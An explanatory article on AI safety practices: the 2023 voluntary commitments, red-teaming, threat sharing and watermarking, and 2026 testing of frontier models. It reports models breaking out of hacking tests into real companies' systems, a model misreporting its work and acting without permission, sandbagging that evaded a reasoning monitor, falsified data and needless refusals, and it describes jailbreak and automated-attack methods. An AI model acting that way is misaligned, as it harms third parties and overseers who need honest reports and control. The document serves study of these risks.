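# Red-team testing, threat-information sharing and watermarking of AI content as industry safety practices

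## The 2023 promises and the terms they use

AI companies use red-teaming, threat-information sharing and content marking to try to limit the harm their products can do. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its developer learns of weaknesses before others exploit them. Information sharing means that developers exchange knowledge about threats and weaknesses with each other and with governments. Content marking adds a visible or hidden sign to AI-generated content so that other people or their software can recognise it. Some of this work is older than today's chatbots (Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018), but the three practices became a common set of industry promises in 2023, when the US government under President Joe Biden obtained public commitments from leading companies.

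### What the companies signed

Seven companies made the promises on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House announced them in a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined in September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). The promises are voluntary, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty.

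The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the full July text, contains eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models, work toward sharing information about risks, and guard unreleased model weights (a model's learned numbers) against theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws and give users a way to recognise AI-generated audio and visual content. The remaining commitments were to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research into societal risks, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

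Where a commitment in the July text mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so these commitments excluded those models and any new model that only equalled them. "Current" could mean as of July 2023, which would bring almost every flagship model since then into scope, or at the time of each new release, which would cover only models more powerful than all earlier ones.

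For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* instead covers models more powerful than the best one the signing company has produced. This rule is stricter for a firm that might never lead the industry, since under the July wording it could have signed without taking on obligations for any particular model. It still leaves out the smaller, cheaper versions that companies often release after a flagship model. The September text is looser in other places. Red-teaming and information sharing need only be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and the list of risks to test for applies only where relevant to a model's capabilities and use.

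Both texts apply until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. Neither specifies a jurisdiction, so it is unclear how they are affected by a law such as the European Union's, which has required marking since August 2026.

### Red-teaming

The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for every major public release of a new model within scope. They said they would pay particular attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws; the effects of connecting a model to tools, including its ability to control physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination. They also promised to publish their procedures and the results of adversarial testing.

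The companies did not promise any particular response to a bad red-team result. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, noted that the text ties no release decision to red-team findings. A company could therefore find a serious fault, report it and release the model anyway without breaking this promise. The text also leaves open whether outsiders test the final version of a model or an earlier one that further training then changes.

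Developers red-team a model before release because attackers will probe it afterward anyway, and a developer can fix only the faults it knows about. Much of the red team's work is searching for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as a trained refusal or a filter on inputs and outputs. After the developer strengthens the safeguards, the team attacks again.

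The term "red team" comes from the US military, which by the 1960s used red teams to model the Soviet Union's behaviour against a "blue team" that stood for the United States, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security adopted the term for exercises that imitate a realistic attacker. In AI its meaning is broader. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry non-profit through which several large developers share threat information, defines red-teaming in *What is red teaming?* as a structured process for probing systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), no longer in force, defined it as structured testing to find flaws, "most often" by adversarial methods, which leaves room for tests that involve no attacker. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking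 in the White House's Executive Order* warned that a definition this broad arguably covers penetration tests, bug bounties and automated scanning, each of which has its own method. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* compared six red-teaming exercises, surveyed the research literature and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, often with a fixed set of tasks. The July text lists red-teaming as one kind of evaluation, which it loosely is, but a red team can also find harms that nobody had thought to test for. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out that safety benchmarks (fixed test sets on which anyone can compare models) measure harms that somebody has already thought of. In one operation they describe, Microsoft's red team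 wanted to know whether a model could run a scam by voice. The team wrote a jailbreak, gave the model persuasion tactics, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, which produced a working prototype of an automated scammer. A list of forbidden questions, however long, would not have revealed that risk. Once a red team has found such a failure, though, evaluators can build a repeatable test for it.

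An audit judges whether a system meets a stated standard, while red-teaming starts from an adversary's aims and looks for weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that people who treat a red-team exercise as an audit risk hearing less about vulnerabilities, presumably because staff who expect to be judged have a reason to keep quiet.

An automated benchmark run arguably counts as red-teaming under the executive order's wording. It doesn't under the narrower and more useful definition, because the questions stay the same whatever the model answers, which means nobody is attacking it. A company that calls a benchmark "red-teaming" has therefore reported how its model does on known problems. Red-teaming can still be automated. In an exercise that the Frontier Model Forum describes, researchers at Google DeepMind had one language model write questions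 for another, called Gopher, while an automatic scorer picked out those that drew offensive replies. They then trained the first model on its successful questions and generated about 500,000 questions in all. This counts as red-teaming because the attack changes according to what works, although it can find only the kinds of failure that the scorer recognises.

The word "external" also needs care, because the White House text uses both "external" and "independent" and defines neither. An external tester is any person or body outside the developer, whether paid, invited, governmental or independent. That includes a contractor who is paid by the developer, tests only what the developer allows and must sign a confidentiality agreement. Confidentiality doesn't stop the contractor from finding faults, and there are good reasons for it when the subject is weapons, but it means the public can learn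 what the contractor found only through the developer. Such testing therefore helps the developer repair faults before release, but gives outsiders little assurance that the developer has repaired them.

### Information sharing

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on a competitor's, and the competitor cannot fix a weakness it doesn't know about. Sharing threat information is meant to help other companies fix the same weakness. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) adds that a developer that learns of a new capability or risk elsewhere may revise its whole policy for handling dangerous models, rather than only fix a single flaw.

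The information-sharing promise has the softest wording of the three. The companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information on trust and safety risks, on dangerous or emergent capabilities and on attempts to get around safeguards. Their only definite commitment was to establish or join a forum for developing common standards, which "can facilitate" the exchange of information. The promise did not require them to share any particular information by any date. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) five days after the July announcement, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Ee and O'Brien suggested that White House backing for the promise might also ease the worry that antitrust law forbids competitors to cooperate on safety.

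The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse with it, by timing, direction and purpose. Sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and serves collective learning. Reporting begins with an event that meets a set definition, runs from the company to an authority and serves oversight, usually under a legal obligation. For example, a developer that chooses to brief a government agency on early red-team findings is sharing information, even though the agency is an authority. The developer is reporting an incident when it notifies the agency of a break-in because a statute requires it to.

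The FMF argues that the two need separate channels, because companies will share less with each other if what they share can trigger a duty to report. Its members have an obvious interest in that conclusion. The argument is still persuasive for near misses, which fall below any sensible reporting threshold but which other developers can learn from.

Publication is different again because it also reaches attackers. Anyone who reads a public description of a working jailbreak can use it before other developers have patched their models. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the FMF describes some of the material it wants to share as "too sensitive to release publicly". But if the material is shared through a closed channel, nobody outside the channel can check it.

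### Marking

To mark AI-generated content, the companies promised "robust" mechanisms, using provenance, watermarking or both, and tools that would let people check whether an item came from the company's system. Provenance is information about where content came from and how it was changed. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, in pixels, sound or word choices, that a matching detector can find. Because the promise allowed either method, a company could keep it without watermarking anything.

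The promise has wide exclusions. It covers only audio and visual content, although the fact sheet referred to "content" in general. Ee and O'Brien noted that the detailed text omits writing, but could not tell whether this was because text is technically difficult to watermark. The executive order, three months later, did include text in its definition of watermarking. The promise also exempts the default voices of AI assistants and content "readily distinguishable from reality", which presumably exempts most cartoons. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user, so it can connect a fake photograph to a generator without revealing who requested it. The promise applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed its marking mechanism, and the text sets no deadline for developing one.

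In theory, viewers, journalists and platforms who can no longer recognise AI content by looking will be able to check it for a sign. Several techniques could provide one. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, lists watermarking, provenance tracking, metadata, labelling, detection and hashing as separate approaches and expects no single one to be enough. The differences become clear when someone takes a screenshot of, for example, an AI-generated picture of a flood that never happened.

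| Technique | Where the information sits | What reads it | After the screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | In a record attached to the file | Software that checks the signature | Gone, because the copy is a new file |
| Watermark | Hidden in the pixels | A matching detector | May survive, because the pixels carry over |
| Fingerprint | In the company's database | A search for a match | May still match |
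| Classifier | Nowhere; nobody has added anything | Software that estimates from the content's features | Can still run, and can still be wrong |
| Visible label | On or beside the picture | People | Depends on what the screenshot takes in |

The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, and users see its records under the name Content Credentials. The cryptographic signature lets software confirm who signed the record and detect later tampering, but it cannot show that the signer told the truth.

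Fingerprinting stores a compact description of each generated item so that anyone with access to the store can later match copies to it. A classifier for AI-written text looks for statistical patterns common in machine prose. It needs no cooperation from the company that made the text, but it may flag a person who happens to write that way. A watermark detector looks for a signal that somebody deliberately added. It also makes mistakes, which researchers measure with two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of marked items that it correctly reports as marked, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it wrongly reports as marked.

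A "made with AI" caption under a post is a label, meaning a notice that people can see or hear, and not a watermark. Usage varies when the words are part of the image itself. DataGuidance, summarising a draft report by the US standards agency NIST, lists "covert or overt" watermarks alongside signed or unsigned metadata, and a logo stamped across a picture would be overt. Keeping "watermark" for the hidden signal is clearer, because anyone can see a stamped logo and crop it out, while a hidden signal is harder to remove but useless to a viewer without the detector. A platform can also use both, by detecting a hidden watermark and then displaying a caption. A caption alone would hardly meet the 2023 promise, which called for robust provenance or watermarking and an identifier of the service or model.

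## Red-team testing inside the company

In internal red-teaming, staff choose a harm and an attacker to imitate, attack the model, grade its replies, fix what failed and attack again. They then report to the people who decide on release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, documents much of this process. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September 2026. Much of the testing concerned whether people could use the model to break into computer systems.

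### Setting up the exercise

What counts as a failure depends on the attacker. In some of the Astra tests, the attacker was a user trying to talk the model out of a refusal. In prompt injection tests, it was a stranger who had planted instructions in material the model would read while working for someone else. OpenAI also tested whether the model would overstep its limits without a human attacker, for example by looking for a way around a denied permission.

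Companies look hardest at the harms named in their own policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of dangerous ability to track: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo, so this kind of testing can miss a serious harm that is hard to measure. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and deals with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

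The team must then decide which version of the model to attack and which safeguards to leave on. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the public product, so the results measure only the model's trained refusals. They show how much protection would remain if the filters failed, but understate the public product's full protection. Anthropic sometimes goes further and tests "helpful-only" models, which lack safety training, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

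A test for dangerous ability also has to draw out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. A short time limit or a missing tool can make a dangerous model look harmless. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluation organisation METR, lists full elicitation among the aims that company policies share. For an August update to GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, OpenAI ran its ability tests at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound on what the model could do. It ran ordinary safety tests at the lowest available setting, because most use happens at that setting.

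### Attacks by hand and by machine

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack language models in conversation and collected nearly 39,000 attacks. The same year, Perez and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated the work in the exercise with Gopher. Developers still use both methods, on a much larger scale. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined human experts and external testers with an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many different harmful requests. The search used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU.

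Automated red-teaming still follows the Gopher pattern, in which an attacker model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a grader scores the answers for harm. The grader is often another language model with a scoring guide. Training uses the score as the attacker's reward, so the attacker becomes more likely to write prompts like the successful ones in the next round.

If harm is the only thing that earns a reward, the attacker soon converges on one trick. Slight rewordings of a prompt that worked will score as well as anything else, and the developer ends up with ten thousand copies of a single fault. Designers therefore add a reward for variety. In a simple version the total reward is

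R = h + w × d

where h is the harm score, d measures how much the prompt differs from those already found, and w sets how much variety counts. Suppose that w is 0.5. A reworded old trick that scores 0.9 for harm and 0.1 for difference earns 0.95. An unfamiliar approach that scores 0.7 for harm and 0.8 for difference earns 1.1, so training favours the new approach. If w is too high, the attacker can collect its reward with prompts that are original and harmless. Perez and colleagues used a related method: they penalised the attacker for drifting too far from the ordinary language model it had started as, which kept its questions from collapsing into one.

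OpenAI uses its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train its models and to test them. A model trained and tested against the same attacker may learn that attacker's patterns without becoming more robust in general. For Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test from an attacker it had kept out of training. It also ran adaptive attackers, likewise kept out of training, that changed their approach over several turns in response to the model's replies. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test, but the fixed tests favor it somewhat because OpenAI's attackers had written those prompts to defeat the earlier models.

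### Grading, repair and retesting

In the adaptive tests, OpenAI scored Astra's replies by whether they could meaningfully help someone do harm, rather than simply counting refusals, because a model can comply with a jailbreak and still give useless instructions. OpenAI separately measured how often the model refused legitimate requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

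Results also depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. OpenAI reports some results by this number, which it calls the "attacker budget", and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. This is much harder than an average suggests. On one set of prompt-injection tests, the average rate of successful defence rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 100 tries would get through at least once about 98% of the time at the old rate and 19% at the new one.

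Developers can repair a weakness by training the model on the attacks that worked, tightening a filter, or limiting who gets access. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it could refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Tighter safeguards also block more legitimate work, such as a security engineer's testing of an employer's network, so developers try to loosen them without helping attackers. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and it maintains that the safeguards are equally robust.

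To retest GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that new training had not reopened old vulnerabilities, and ran its latest automated attackers to look for new ones. Both kinds of retest are necessary because robustness does not reliably carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI found that Astra's resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, and it adjusted the model's refusals for high-risk requests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, judged that this only partly solved the problem.

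### From test results to a release decision

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do for a user if it obeyed them fully, while tests of safeguards measure how much of that a real user could obtain. A high score for dangerous capabilities raises the standard that the safeguards have to meet, but does not by itself prevent a release.

Ability tests of GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI to conclude that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before release for models rated "High", the lower level, and during development as well for those rated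 "Critical". To meet this requirement, OpenAI encrypted the model's saved versions, monitored all internal use that involved tools, and made the model pass alignment tests (tests of whether it behaves as people intend) before staff could use it widely. It paused internal work that did not comply.

The safeguard tests then helped OpenAI justify a general release, but they did not justify giving everyone the same model. OpenAI initially reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for a group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar split, with one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and goes to approved users. With the 5.2 versions, if Fable's filters block a request in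 either field, an older Claude model answers it. A worrying result in an ability test can thus lead a company to restrict access to a model, where a yes-or-no decision might have kept it from releasing the model at all.

The decision still depends on judgement, because there is no agreed way to convert test scores into a level of danger. In a biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, expert teams used the model on difficult research scenarios. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its higher biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed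 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed it. He disagreed with a separate decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

The people who make these judgements work for the developer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The company can also change the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was rewriting it in August 2026, weeks before Astra's release. By November the framework required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these reviews and the company's new use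 of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal tests have stopped at least one major release. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that it had got worse in two areas. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

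In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carried the Journal's article, Jain described a trade-off. Developers want a model to keep working when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", but the same persistence can take a model beyond what the user authorised. A filter against dangerous requests would not have solved this, because the faults could appear during ordinary work for an honest user.

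The decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, where it had launched products before, so it probably had a commercial cost. It is good evidence that internal testers can sometimes overrule a launch plan, but weaker evidence of how serious a problem must be to stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, after finding that it matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI evidently considered this problem, which resembles the honesty problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, mild enough to accept, and outsiders can't easily check that judgment.

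### Tests that reached real systems

Tests of dangerous abilities can cause harm, because developers often run them on powerful models without the usual safeguards. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common cybersecurity test, the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The target should be fictional and have no connection to the internet.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from such a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to the programmer Willison (2026), they were trying to get the solutions to the test. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three cases of Claude models breaking into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case that this search had missed, then widened the search to about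 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Identified the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
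| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and entered a security company's systems | Repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application after failing to reach its assigned target | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

All four cases happened in tests that the same outside partner built. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and nobody had told the models which systems were off limits. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It believes that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the attacks, and OpenAI concluded much the same about the Hugging Face break-in. When testers remove those safeguards, the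 isolation of the test environment has to keep attacks from reaching outside systems.

In July Anthropic called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to mistake real systems for simulated ones. In a later analysis, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. The model still attacked when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

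The same method undercut July's most encouraging finding. Anthropic had pointed out that only the newest of the three models stopped by itself, which suggested that newer models might behave better. When researchers reran that model from points in the transcript, it usually carried on attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck. A simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident provides better evidence of improvement. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer rate is still high, and a simulation is an imperfect guide to behaviour on the real internet.

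Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this severe in its pre-release tests. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope, but it has since added one.

Both companies also began to attack and defend their own test environments. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened and red-teamed its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Teams of its strongest models now try to reach the internet or escape other security boundaries so engineers can find the gaps. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens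 AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Containment failed again on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. This time, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Fast detection limited the damage after the network restrictions failed, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that isolation alone is not enough.

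According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought a research exemption in the EU's AI Act might cover this kind of testing.

### Access, incentives and time

Anthropic could correct its first account because it had the models, the transcripts and the training data. Its staff could rerun an incident from any point, examine a model's internal activity and search past training for the same behaviour. Someone with only a chat window cannot do any of this. Insiders can also test a model during training and change it when they find a fault.

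In-house red-teamers also work for companies that want to launch products. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the strongest version of that charge. Anthropic also chose to disclose break-ins that the two victims it had reached by then had not noticed, which counts against extending the strongest version to the wider industry. But Anthropic's July report presented its models more favorably than later evidence justified. The company blames its hurry to disclose, which may well be the full explanation. Still, an outside reviewer with no stake in the models might have been slower to accept the models' stated reasons.

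Lack of time is a problem even for testers whose employer wants honest answers. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cybersecurity ability and released the model 27 days later. On 9 September it revised the system card to add that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. On 22 September it corrected health-test results from a misconfigured evaluation. A longer review might have caught both problems before launch, though neither revision shows that the release was a mistake. OpenAI continues automated red-teaming after release, which helps find what the first round missed, but the public is already using the model by then.

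## Red-team testing by outsiders

External testers have less reason than a developer's own staff to want a launch to go ahead, but they usually have less access to the model and less time to test it. The table gives the usual terms of five common arrangements, though agreements vary and few are public.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the questions | Access | Length | Who controls publication |
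|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted experts | The developer | Mostly the developer | Set by contract; often an unreleased model | From a two-day workshop to a whole testing period | The developer |
| Specialist evaluators | Donors or the developer | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | An unreleased model, sometimes without safeguards or with visible reasoning | Often days | The evaluator, but the developer may be able to block confidential material |
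| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute, sometimes using the developer's list of harmful requests | Similar to specialist evaluators, by voluntary agreement | Often days or weeks before release; testing can continue afterwards | The institute for its own reports, the developer for its system card |
| Rival laboratories | Each laboratory | The laboratory doing the testing | Public models with some filters relaxed | Several weeks in 2025 | Each laboratory, after showing the other its results |
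| Contests and bug bounties | Sponsors or the developer | The organiser sets goals; participants choose attacks | A chat window or simulated tools | About a month for a large contest; bounties can stay open | The organiser or the developer |

Contracted experts often help design tests instead of attacking the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help decide which scores on its biology tests would indicate danger. It also brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders for two days to plan for more capable models. To look for jailbreaks, it used four unnamed private red-teaming firms.

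Specialist evaluators tend to focus on one kind of danger. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, SecureBio tests models' biological abilities, Irregular tests their hacking abilities, and METR measures how long a task a model can complete by itself. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it uses free model access and computing credits.

The best-known government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024, when both were called AI Safety Institutes, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has since announced agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A government tester may still depend on a developer for its test questions. When AISI attacked GPT-5.5's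 safeguards in 2026, it found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request in a set supplied by OpenAI, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The test could not show whether OpenAI's set had left anything out.

### What each level of access reveals

A tester with only the public product can send requests and read the replies, which evaluators call black-box access. This is enough to find jailbreaks that an ordinary attacker could find, but it is a poor way to measure dangerous ability, because the tester can't tell whether the model could have answered a question it refused. This uncertainty can be large. In one of OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra answered 48% of the questions correctly, but scored 63% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers.

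Testing a version without safeguards removes much of that uncertainty. SecureBio received such a version of Astra and asked it to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. Astra's copies reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for copies made by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio also tested a version with safeguards, which refused 83% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95% of the harmless ones.

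Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A tester who can read this text may be able to tell whether a model broke a rule by mistake or knowingly, and whether it suspected it was being tested. Summaries of the reasoning are a weak substitute, and in AISI's tests of Astra up to 80% of them were missing on long hacking exercises. Even the full text may be becoming less useful. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

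White-box access gives testers the model's weights, its architecture and its internal activity as it runs. With the weights, a tester can retrain a model to stop refusing, or look inside it for signs of deception that don't appear in its written reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes this from "outside-the-box" access to material such as source code, training data and a company's internal test results. Outsiders rarely get either kind of access, though anyone can download the weights of open-weight models. AISI tested two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

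*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three packages that pair each level of access to a model with a matching amount of background information. The fullest package combines white-box access with comprehensive information, and might suit a model whose abilities have increased sharply or whose release depends on the test results. Astra arguably qualified, given its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, but the outside access that OpenAI describes did not include the model's weights.

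### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI built a new test for Astra after other models had attacked real open-source projects. The test put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models generated the responses to Astra's actions, so Astra could not reach any real system.

According to OpenAI's system card, Astra took malicious action against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Clear instructions therefore prevent most of this behaviour, although real users will not always give them. Astra often noted in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions.

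AISI also measured how much Astra could do without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read. Under this condition, Astra could solve mathematics problems with an estimated difficulty of 31 minutes about half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same success rate on 3.6-minute problems. AISI warned that the 31-minute figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. AISI did not finish testing whether Astra could escape monitoring during longer tasks, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

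Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra for three days and could see its reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% of Apollo's samples at the second-highest reasoning setting.

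Outside testers don't always find a model's most dangerous ability. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges and did not break any fully hardened target. But when OpenAI's own specialists let up to 64 subagents work on similar problems, Astra broke into the official release of a hardened browser after 41 hours in total. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold depends largely on attacks against hardened targets, so Irregular's results alone might have left Astra below it.

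Readers also got different impressions of Astra from different documents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary published at launch, described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and did not report any named outside tester's findings, which appeared in the much longer system card. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported separately that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This need not contradict OpenAI's own comparison, which covered a wider range of behaviour and found fewer severe problems with Astra. But the system card's account of AISI's test did not include AISI's comparison with earlier models, which is a good reason for testers to publish their own reports.

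Irregular also published its own report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which breaks down the results by difficulty. The largest gain was on the easy challenges, where Astra's success rate rose from 14% to 63%. On the hard ones it rose from 17% to 39%. The total in the system card does not show this difference.

### Rival laboratories test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They relaxed some of the filters around the models so that the tests could run, and exchanged results before publishing them in August.

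*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. An automated auditor put models into invented situations, such as running a city's water supply during a drought, and kept up the pretence for many turns. The auditor was a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals, working from 250 starting prompts. Each model's score came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model graded the behaviour, usually without being told which model it was grading.

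OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, which sometimes extended to encouraging apparent delusions. But o3 had the highest rate of needless refusals, at about 4% of these deliberately extreme conversations.

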